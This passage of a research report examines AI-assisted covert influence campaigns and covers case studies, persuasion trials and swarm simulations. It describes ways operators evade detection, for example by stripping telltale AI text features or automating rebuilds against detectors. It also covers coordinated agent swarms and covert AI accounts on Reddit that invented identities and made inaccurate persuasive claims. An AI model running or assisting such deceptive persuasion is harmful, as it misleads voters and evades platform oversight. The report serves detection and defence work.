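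The network's sites published an average of about 127 articles each. Most of the articles drew little visible response, so Anthropic rated the network Category Two.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to identify divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, which republished Russian and Chinese state media without naming them. Its operators also fabricated intelligence files about an opposition politician and civil society groups.

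Anthropic found no sign that real communities had picked up the material, and rated the platform Category Two. BBS's dashboard recorded millions of views for one senior official's account, but its operators could set how many artificial views an account received, so a customer could pay for a million views and reach very few people. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. BBS also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

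Smaller operators sell similar services. In Kenya, someone used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets praising the energy minister and attacking the opposition, and used the same template to advertise retail brands. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain that also seemed to be the work of a marketing company.

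Hiring a firm gives a sponsor some of the concealment that a cut-out, or intermediary, provided in the Cold War. Investigators who trace the false news sites to an advertising agency still do not know who paid it.

### Israeli, Emirati and Iranian exile campaigns

Russia, China and Iran account for most of the cases OpenAI has publicised, but governments and groups friendlier to the West have used AI in the same way. In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published a study of a campaign it called PRISONBREAK, in which more than 50 fake accounts on X urged Iranians to rise up against their government. Most of the accounts had been active only since January 2025.

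On 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. One of the fake accounts posted a video of the explosion that was almost certainly AI-generated, apparently while the attack was still going on. Other posts called on people to go to the prison and free the inmates.

The Citizen Lab took the timing as evidence that the operators knew about the strike in advance. It thought an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, most likely ran the accounts, but it had no direct proof. Most posts got limited engagement, though some reached tens of thousands of views. The campaign did not bring about the revolt it called for.

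In an earlier Israeli case, KQED reports, the political marketing firm Stoic used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Facebook, Instagram and X, and to invent biographies for fake accounts. *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the work to win American support for the war in Gaza, but the ministry denied it.

Anthropic linked another campaign "with high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner. Its operator ran about 300 fake accounts that attacked the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. The operator also used Claude to write reports for a front that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation, and testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in one part of its account that someone delivered ghost-written testimony at a live session,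 but says in the case study that it could not confirm the testimony reached its audience. If it did, the diplomats in the room heard an interested government's words from witnesses who appeared independent. The campaign was rated Category Three.

People working for media outlets of the Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to impersonate a real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts, copied his account and held live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was helping to write the replies. The operation was rated only Category Two, but the rating scale does not measure private conversations or the danger they might create for someone inside Iran.

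Western governments' use of AI for covert influence is less well documented. The American military's campaign in the Philippines against Chinese vaccines ended before ChatGPT existed.

### Did AI text produce the reach?

The table compares the campaigns by what their operators used AI for and how the material reached people. Bogus Bylines has two rows because OpenAI rated its articles and comments separately.

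| Campaign | Main use of AI | Route to an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Fake accounts | One |
| LKM | Thousands of news articles | Its own false news sites and fake accounts | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Software, rewritten news, false files | Fake accounts and a false news site | Two |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | Comments | Fake accounts | Two |
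| Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Its own website and Telegram channels | Three (low) |
| Emirati campaign | Reports, testimony, planning | Fake accounts and a false organisation | Three |
| Bogus Bylines: articles | Polishing articles, emails to editors | Real news outlets | Four |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Scripts, posts, staff management | Radio station and local news outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark | Reports to superiors, some forgeries | Schools and real news outlets | Five |

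Judging by the ratings, reach seems to have come from older assets such as newspapers and a radio station. This pattern is partly circular, because Nimmo's scale puts a campaign in Category Four when mainstream media repeat its content. Any operator who gets an article into a real newspaper will therefore score higher than one who does not, whatever the size of the audience.

A better test is to compare how much each operation published. LKM published about 90 times as many articles as Bogus Bylines, but hardly anyone seems to have responded. If producing a lot of text were enough to win an audience, LKM should have had the largest one in the table. In Bogus Bylines, the same people used the same model to write articles and comments, but only the articles got into outlets that already had readers. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also found that, among the 30 covert influence operations it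 has exposed, those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

AI may still have helped some operators to get into those outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians authentic-sounding English, which they would have struggled to produce a few years ago. An editor who rejects clumsy prose might accept the same argument in fluent English. A skilled translator could also have done the job, so AI probably just increased the number of organisations able to afford it. In Dark Clark, the operators relied mainly on fake emails and the recruitment of researchers, and a good forger could have managed both without AI.

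AI also reduced the number of people needed. One man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for video channels supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic described the operation as semi-autonomous because it ran with little supervision once he had set it up. Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms and rated the operation Category Three, but found no evidence of a wider audience.

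This is the closest any of these cases came to a sponsor delegating a campaign to AI. The Mojahedin operators also kept instructions in their AI agent's long-term memory, so that it could keep producing content without someone directing every session. But people chose the aims and targets in both campaigns, and a committee reviewed the Mojahedin material. None of the campaigns was the kind of AI swarm Schroeder and colleagues predicted, so their modest results are weak evidence of how well such a swarm would do.

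### Old fronts and new ones

OpenAI found it striking that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Social Research Center, with its unwitting staff, resembled the fronts that the CIA paid for in the 1950s and 1960s. The Iranian articles are similar to the CIA's news services in Europe. The Peruvian hoax spread from one country to the press of another, as the KGB's story about AIDS had, but it took about two months instead of more than two years.

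A few officers of the American student association had to know about the CIA's money, and the secret came out through one of them. The staff of the Social Research Center, by contrast, dealt with an invented director, so there may have been nobody in Latin America who could have confessed. The people running the center gave themselves away by typing their reports into ChatGPT.

A front built this way is safer from its own employees but offers its sponsor less. The student association and Chile's Christian Democrats already had members and a reputation when the CIA began to pay them. A newly invented research centre has neither, and its sponsor must spend years acquiring them. False news sites like LKM's cost even less but have even less standing with their audience.

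### What the companies can see

OpenAI and Anthropic report only the campaigns they catch on their own services, and they usually see only part of each one. Most of Dark Clark's work did not involve ChatGPT, and the Burke Institute's articles came from elsewhere. The operators of Stop News made their videos with other companies' tools. In July 2026, INPACT, the group behind All Eyes on Wagner, published "The SVR Arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude in the Central African Republic". Lautman reports that the investigation found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both models, so neither company alone could have seen everything the organisation did with AI.

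Some requests also look innocent, such as those to translate a text or build a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that a meaningful share of the activity the company investigates falls into this "gray zone". An operator who asks only for translations may never attract attention, so operators this careful are probably missing from the table.

The low ratings could therefore mean that AI-assisted campaigns usually fail, or that the companies mostly catch weak ones. Ratings may also be low because the companies sometimes ban an operator before its campaign has had time to find an audience, as Anthropic believes it did with LKM. The reports cannot show how LKM's sites would have done after another year, but their 8,913 articles had drawn little response.

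Chinese operations are probably the most under-represented. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for what its operators call "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines, where American companies can't observe their use. OpenAI could not explain why the people behind the data centre and tariff campaigns had used ChatGPT at all.

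## What do experiments show about AI persuasion and coordination?

In controlled trials, a short conversation with an AI model moves people's political opinions by roughly 3 to 13 points out of 100, and AI models do better than expert human persuaders. Most of the change fades within months. In simulations, groups of AI agents can coordinate a campaign with little instruction. But neither kind of experiment tests whether a campaign can get strangers to pay attention, which is where most real AI-assisted campaigns have failed.

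### Trials of AI persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest trial of AI persuasion. British adults talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which took nine minutes on average. The more than 91,000 conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

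Hackenburg and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 10.5 points in conversation, but by only 6.9 points when they read a 200-word message it had written. A month after talking to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, participants had kept 36 to 42 per cent of the change in their opinions.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested support for candidates instead of policies in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, their models moved voters in the United States, Canada and Poland towards the candidate they had initially liked less. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai put the shift at two to three points in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) gives nearly four points for the American trials. About a third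 of the effect remained after a month.

Some people also changed how they said they would vote. In the United States, the model supporting Kamala Harris persuaded one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for her, and the model supporting Donald Trump persuaded one in 35, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*. In Canada and Poland, the figure was about one in ten. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might differ in a real campaign.

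The newest large trial, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 participants did not know whether their partner was human. The six AI models moved opinions on British policies by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters (including four world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for random members of the public. The debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

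The models' advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write short messages at a human pace, the models did no better than coached debaters.

In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

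### Many claims, not all of them true

In the 2026 trial, unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed-down versions. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

Models were less accurate when they tried to be as informative as possible. In the 2025 trial, 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to persuade with facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the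 reason people changed their minds.

Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of these claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

Tailoring arguments to the individual helped little. Giving models information about the participant added only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the much larger 2025 trial found a substantial one.

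Training a model to persuade made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, matching one version of GPT-4o.

People can resist AI persuasion to some extent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning before the conversation. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. Both defences require people to know that they are talking to an AI, which a covert operator would hide.

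### From opinions to actions

A sponsor who wants to steer events needs people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had a sizeable effect on whether participants signed petitions. However, the conversations that changed opinions most were not necessarily the ones that produced signatures, and packing conversations with information worked less well for prompting action than for changing opinions.

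In the last study of the 2026 trial, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Giving part of a small bonus is also far easier than changing a vote or joining a protest.

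### The secret test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in all these trials, had not agreed to take part in research. They posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments, which came from 33 accounts. For each discussion, AI models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose one, which the account posted after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which AI had guessed from earlier posts. The models were instructed not to prioritise ethical considerations.

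Users of the ChangeMyView forum award a "delta" to someone who has changed their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so the comments apparently persuaded some people. But the forum attracts users who have volunteered to hear the other side, and the deltas do not show whether those users kept their new opinions.

The experiment had ended before the backlash began, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's own timeline, although they write that the backlash halted it. The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished posting, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit then banned the accounts, the draft paper on the results was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

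Users objected that no one had asked for their consent and that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed automation. They were especially angry that the accounts had invented professions and personal traumas. Some also pointed out that the researchers could not be sure they were arguing with people, which would undermine the results.

The analysis of the comments supports the complaint about invented identities. About 43 per cent of the comments claimed a social or professional identity or a relevant experience, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience for authority. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as research or laws. Nearly all disagreed with the user or corrected something, but 73 per cent also conceded a point or acknowledged a concern.

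Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. This suggests that the AI accounts argued differently from people, although the human comments came from other discussions. Jaidka and Ahmed also found cues for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in 24 per cent of comments. They describe these cues as especially common, but vivid examples used as evidence of how common something is appeared more often, in 44 per cent.

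### Simulated campaigns

The Zurich accounts worked separately. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI agents might work together in a simulated version of Twitter with 50 agents. Ten of them, the operators, had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom were sympathetic to the campaign.

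The experiment had three versions. In the first, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan |
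|---|---|---|---|
| Density of interactions among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Operators' re-shares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of what operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

A density of 1 would mean that every operator had interacted with every other. By this measure, knowing who their teammates were led operators to coordinate as much as planning together did. When operators knew who their teammates were, they copied and promoted posts that were already doing well, so they did not need a plan to support one another.

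Planning still helped the agents spread the message. Knowing who their teammates were produced only about two-fifths of the total increase in re-share similarity and in use of the hashtag. Density may also understate the benefit of planning, because ten agents soon run out of new teammates to interact with.

Orlando and colleagues say no version of the prompt included coordination guidelines, but they write in their appendix that the one naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". If it did, the names alone may not explain the increase. The result also comes from a single AI model. If it holds more widely, an investigator who seized a swarm's records might find a goal and a list of accounts but no plan.

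*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation, with 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 operators. A manager agent, which did not post, guided the operators through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the campaign. One campaign was meant to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another was meant to reduce trust in public institutions.

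The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with one that had the same civilians but no operators. To measure the campaign's effect, they subtracted the change in opinion without operators from the change with them. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns on Russia and insects each moved opinions 0.13 points in the intended direction, and the campaign on public institutions moved them 0.34 points. Another run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could work at that scale.

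Olejnik and colleagues say these figures do not estimate real-world persuasion. When a simulated civilian sees a post, an AI model rates how relevant and persuasive it is. The program multiplies that rating by factors such as the civilian's trust in the source and a preset rate of opinion change. Halving the preset rate would halve the effect of each post, even if the operators did the same things. The simulation also had one operator for every ten civilians, which would mean five million fake accounts in a country of 50 million people.

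### Are swarms a new kind of threat?

Schroeder and colleagues, who defined the AI swarm, argue that it would differ from older campaigns in more than speed. It could combine the scale of automated accounts, which used to repeat themselves, with the variety of human operators, who could write convincingly but only slowly. It could also test many messages at once, learn from the responses and stay in a community for years.

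They worry most about false agreement. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and agreement is good evidence when people reached their views independently. A swarm could fake this independence. If 30 apparent neighbours with different styles and histories all oppose a new hostel, a resident may conclude that the town opposes it, even if no single message was persuasive.

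Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass critics until they withdraw from public life and to fill the web with false material that later AI models will learn from. They say that whether these harms occur depends largely on how platforms choose what to show.

Their example of the limits of human labour, the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, is questionable. The campaign's posts made up a small part of what users saw and mostly reached people who already agreed. If the campaign failed because people were slow and expensive, AI would remove that obstacle, but cheaper writing would not solve these other two problems.

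Sceptics argue that attention and distribution limit influence more than content does. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 trial that the reach of digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, would cost $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning. That saving would be too small to transform politics. The estimate is based on simulations and could change if reaching people becomes easier.

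Some researchers see merit in both arguments. David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who were senior authors on the 2025 persuasion trial, also co-wrote the paper on swarms. The trials measured what one AI model can do in one conversation. The strongest argument about swarms concerns many agents that seem to agree, which none of these experiments tested on real people.

There is also little evidence from real campaigns. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and expect people working with AI to be the more immediate problem. They also show that counting the people a swarm reaches directly can understate its influence. Only about 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025,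 which limits a swarm's direct audience, but that audience includes many of the journalists, politicians and teachers who pass on what they read to everyone else.

### From a measured shift to an election

A simple calculation shows how much reach matters:

lasting average shift = measured shift × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a covert campaign gets 1 per cent of a country's voters to hold a conversation like those in the 2026 trial. The measured shift was 12.9 points and about 14 per cent of it lasted, so the average opinion across the electorate would move by 12.9 × 0.01 × 0.14, or about 0.02 points. Reaching 10 per cent of voters would move it by about 0.2 points.

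Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to the measured shift. Reaching 10 per cent of voters instead of 1 per cent would multiply the overall effect by ten.

The campaign would need 400,000 conversations to reach 1 per cent of voters. At the trial's median of 14 minutes each, they would take about 93,000 hours, or roughly 50 people working full-time for a year. AI could hold those conversations, but the campaign would still need 400,000 people willing to discuss politics with a stranger. The trials paid people to take part and included no rival persuader.

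The American voters who changed sides allow a more direct estimate of the effect on votes than opinion scores do. Suppose half the electorate opposes the sponsor's candidate, and one in 21 of the opponents who talk to the AI switches sides. Suppose also that a third of the switchers are still on the new side after a month, just as a third of the shift in opinions remained, and that none would have switched without the AI.

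| Opposing voters reached | Vote share gained immediately | Vote share gained after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05 points | 0.02 points |
| 20% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 100% | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |

Levin estimated that covert foreign help in elections gained the favored side 2.3 points on average. To match that, the AI would have to talk to nearly every opposing voter just before the election. Even at the Canadian and Polish rate of one in ten, it would need to reach almost half of them. Changing the result of a very close race would take far less, since a gain of 0.2 points reverses a lead of up to 0.4.

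The calculation assumes one conversation per person, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last longer. It also assumes the sponsor has to find an audience, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Anyone who controlled a popular chatbot, or could secretly alter its answers, might reach a large share of voters without creating fake accounts.

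Some events do not depend on public opinion. The Stasi's 1972 operation needed only a few votes in parliament. The Peruvian hoax needed schools to believe that an emailed instruction was genuine, not to change their political views. The persuasion trials did not measure how well AI can deceive people with fake instructions like this.

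## Can AI-driven covert campaigns be detected and traced?

Investigators exposed several AI-assisted campaigns in 2026. They relied on tips, careless web hosting and what the operators typed into chatbots more than on recognising machine-written text, which seldom exposed a campaign. Identifying the sponsor was harder, and some investigations traced the campaign only to a country or a contractor.

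Detecting and tracing a covert campaign involves three tasks: recognizing that content is artificial, recognizing that accounts are working together, and establishing who is behind them (attribution). Success at one does not settle the others. For example, a model may have written a post for an honest person with poor English, and a hundred accounts that act together may belong to members of a trade union.

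### Recognising machine-written text

Readers can look for writing habits typical of AI models, and software can compare a text's statistical patterns with those in samples from people and models. A developer can also build a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into everything its model writes.

People are poor at recognising AI-written disinformation. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) cites a study by Williams and colleagues that tested 13 models on election disinformation and found that readers could tell AI text from human text only 42 per cent of the time. If there were equal numbers of each, guessing would have done slightly better. Software may do better, but a high score on one test is little evidence that a detector will work on text from a newer model or text that an operator has edited.

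Operators also remove the signs of AI writing that they know about. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two campaigns, one in Argentina and one in Africa, in which published articles lacked the long dashes that ChatGPT had put in. On a Ghanaian news site, the deletions left garbled text. Anthropic found operators who kept lists of banned words in their AI agents' instructions. A watermark would not help against an operator who runs an open-weight model and can switch the watermark off.

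Evasion can also be automated. Anthropic describes suspected Russian state hackers who used AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it was no longer detected. A propagandist with access to a text detector could use the same method on articles.

The company that runs a model has a better way to trace a campaign, because it can compare published text with its own records. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network of Telegram and X accounts, had generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts. Outsiders would have seen six differently worded tweets from accounts with no obvious connection. OpenAI could link them because it had a record of the whole batch, although it could not establish how the text had reached the accounts.

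### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Suppose a million accounts are discussing an election, and a covert operator runs 1,000 of them. Suppose also that a detector catches 95 per cent of the operator's accounts and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the genuine ones. It would flag 950 of the operator's accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so about 91 per cent of the flagged accounts would be genuine.

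Genuine accounts far outnumber the covert ones a detector is looking for. For even half its alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine account in 1,050.

A second clue helps a great deal. Suppose the operator opened 80 per cent of its accounts in the same fortnight, but only 1 per cent of the genuine accounts were opened then.

| Invented example | Operator's accounts | Genuine accounts | Share of alarms that are correct |
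|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Flagged and opened in that fortnight | 760 | 100 | 88% |

The improvement depends on the two clues being unrelated. If new users' writing were more likely to set off the detector, more than 100 genuine accounts would remain under suspicion.

Detectors of AI text also can't distinguish a covert campaign from genuine users who write or translate posts with AI, however accurate the detectors become. Suppose a platform has 999,000 genuine accounts, one in five of which use AI this way, and 1,000 accounts run by an operator who uses it for everything. A perfect detector would flag all 1,000 of the operator's accounts and 199,800 genuine ones, so only about one flagged account in 200 would belong to the campaign.

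Covert operators can also benefit from false alarms. The Chinese user in OpenAI's February 2026 account, whom the company linked to law enforcement, described a plan to silence a critic called Hui Bo on X. Operators would insult him until he argued back, then file thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. But by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up imitation accounts instead.

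### Recognising coordination

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) explains that older campaigns could be detected by their repeated wording, sudden bursts of posts, accounts with little history and inability to hold a conversation. AI can vary the wording and keep up a conversation, and software can give accounts a history. The platform that a Turkish company built to manipulate Malaysian elections, for example, ran ordinary-looking activity on its fake accounts for a period before using them, and regularly changed their internet addresses.

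Technical records are harder to disguise than writing. The campaign in Argentina, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader, used Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets and were all created on 14 and 15 October 2025. Facebook shows where the managers of some pages are located, and it listed the managers of these pages in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI likewise found five accounts on the social network Bluesky that imitated Hui Bo, all created on the same day.

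Operators can spread out registrations and posts over time, but this may defeat their purpose. A topic trends only if many accounts post about it at about the same time, and investigators look for that pattern. A campaign that aims to befriend people over several months doesn't need such bursts of activity and can be much less conspicuous.

Sharing patterns may also remain detectable when the wording of posts changes. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, when AI agents knew their teammates, almost all their re-shares were of one another's posts. An operator could obscure this pattern by telling the agents to share more outsiders' posts, but they would then promote their own message less.

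Even clear evidence of coordination does not prove deception. Members of a church or fan club may all post the same appeal within an hour. Investigators also need evidence that the people involved are hiding who they are or who directs them.

### Naming the sponsor

Investigators usually attribute a campaign in stages, first to a country, then to an organisation, and then to whoever ordered or paid for the work. Anthropic's investigation of LKM stopped at the advertising agency. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI did not formally attribute Dark Clark to any organisation, despite signs of a link to Politology.

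Language and working hours provide early clues. One group of ChatGPT users drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, but they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China and worked mostly during mainland business hours. The Burke Institute, supposedly based in Israel, published an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that government the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic language.

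The institute's operators had told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but the slip was in an article that ChatGPT had not written. Such mistakes should become rarer as more operators use good models for all their writing. A sponsor could also frame another country by using a model to add telltale turns of phrase instead of removing them.

Other clues have also become less reliable. Anthropic says the sophistication of a computer intrusion no longer indicates who is responsible, because AI lets individuals do work that once required a state's resources. Users in countries where AI companies don't offer their services hide their location with virtual private networks (VPNs). In one extortion case, the attackers stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks, so the service's billing records would have pointed to the victim.

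A shared target is even weaker evidence of a common sponsor. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and tried to generate insults against Li Ying, a dissident whom the law enforcement user's colleagues had also harassed. The overlap is consistent with a common sponsor, but many supporters of the Chinese government dislike Li.

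Payment records, such as Politology's invoices for AI models, are harder to fake. Inside knowledge is also harder to fake, and the operators of the PRISONBREAK accounts seem to have had some about the air strike on Evin prison.

Sponsors rarely confirm that they ran a covert campaign, so nobody can say how often attributions are correct. Moscow eventually admitted its part in the AIDS story, but most of the campaigns of 2026 have no such confirmation. When investigators call an attribution "very likely", they are giving their judgement rather than a measured success rate.

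### How investigators found the campaigns of 2026

Some cases began with a tip. INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project alerted Anthropic to the operator behind the pro-Russian radio broadcasts in the Central African Republic, and its reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the campaign in Africa.

That campaign had placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's research database and the university library and found no trace of him. His photograph matched one of a St Petersburg law student on a Russian legal networking site. OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's name, and any of the editors could have made the same checks.

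Anthropic found LKM while investigating influence operations in the region around the Democratic Republic of Congo. On 11 September 2025, several of LKM's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The articles differed in tone to suit different audiences, but their timing revealed that the sites were coordinated. LKM had also registered the sites' addresses from France within ten weeks and run them all through a single installation on shared hosting. This let Anthropic connect about 70 apparently independent newsrooms to one customer. Separate hosting would have hidden the connection better, but it would have cost more and taken more work.

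Anthropic discovered the Malaysian platform by monitoring how customers use Claude. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with social media posts that ChatGPT had generated, which led OpenAI to the website the posts advertised. Neither company said it had started with a detector of AI text on the open internet.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute's website was still publishing after OpenAI's disclosure and still listed UNICEF as a partner, though UNICEF denied being one. OpenAI can ban users from ChatGPT but has no power over websites hosted elsewhere.

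### The records that AI companies hold

An operator who asks ChatGPT to improve a report to his superior gives a copy to OpenAI, an American company, whereas a Cold War officer's cables stayed in his own agency's files. OpenAI learned about most of Dark Clark this way, including, according to NPR, campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The Iranian operators who invented journalists also used ChatGPT to draft internal reports.

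The Chinese law enforcement user left an even clearer record. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included complaints from invented foreign residents and posts to stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

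OpenAI searched for a hashtag named in the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found it on X, Pixiv (an art site) and Blogspot (a blogging service), in posts that began in late October. One X account that used the hashtag had earlier attacked Li Ying, which linked the campaign to previous harassment. The refusal did not stop the operation, but the user's requests gave investigators something to search for.

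OpenAI published its findings in February 2026, four months after the user's first request, whereas the CIA's plot against Patrice Lumumba took fifteen years to become public.

AI companies can also see a campaign earlier than social media companies, which usually notice one only after its posts are circulating. Anthropic says it can observe operators choosing targets and writing material, but cannot follow the material once they publish it. AI and social media companies therefore need to share information to follow a campaign from planning to publication.

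A single request often seems innocent, so OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour over time. It must also check what operators write about their own activities. It matched a hashtag and a fake obituary of a living dissident to material online, but could not verify a claim that Chinese officers had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate someone.

### Models that run out of sight

The same Chinese reports suggest that investigators could lose this source of evidence when operators run AI models on local machines. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, including 300 operators in one province, who used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, write content and keep internal records. Most of the models were Chinese, open-weight and run locally. A monthly report said that teams had tried the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects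 in images.

The posts OpenAI found about Takaichi did not appear to come from its own models, though it could not confirm this. It knew about the operation only because one person preferred ChatGPT for paperwork, and would have missed it if that person had used Qwen2.5 instead.

Platforms can still see the accounts that post a local model's output. By the user's own estimate, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within days. They would have had to identify the accounts by their behaviour, since they could not see what anyone had typed into a local model.

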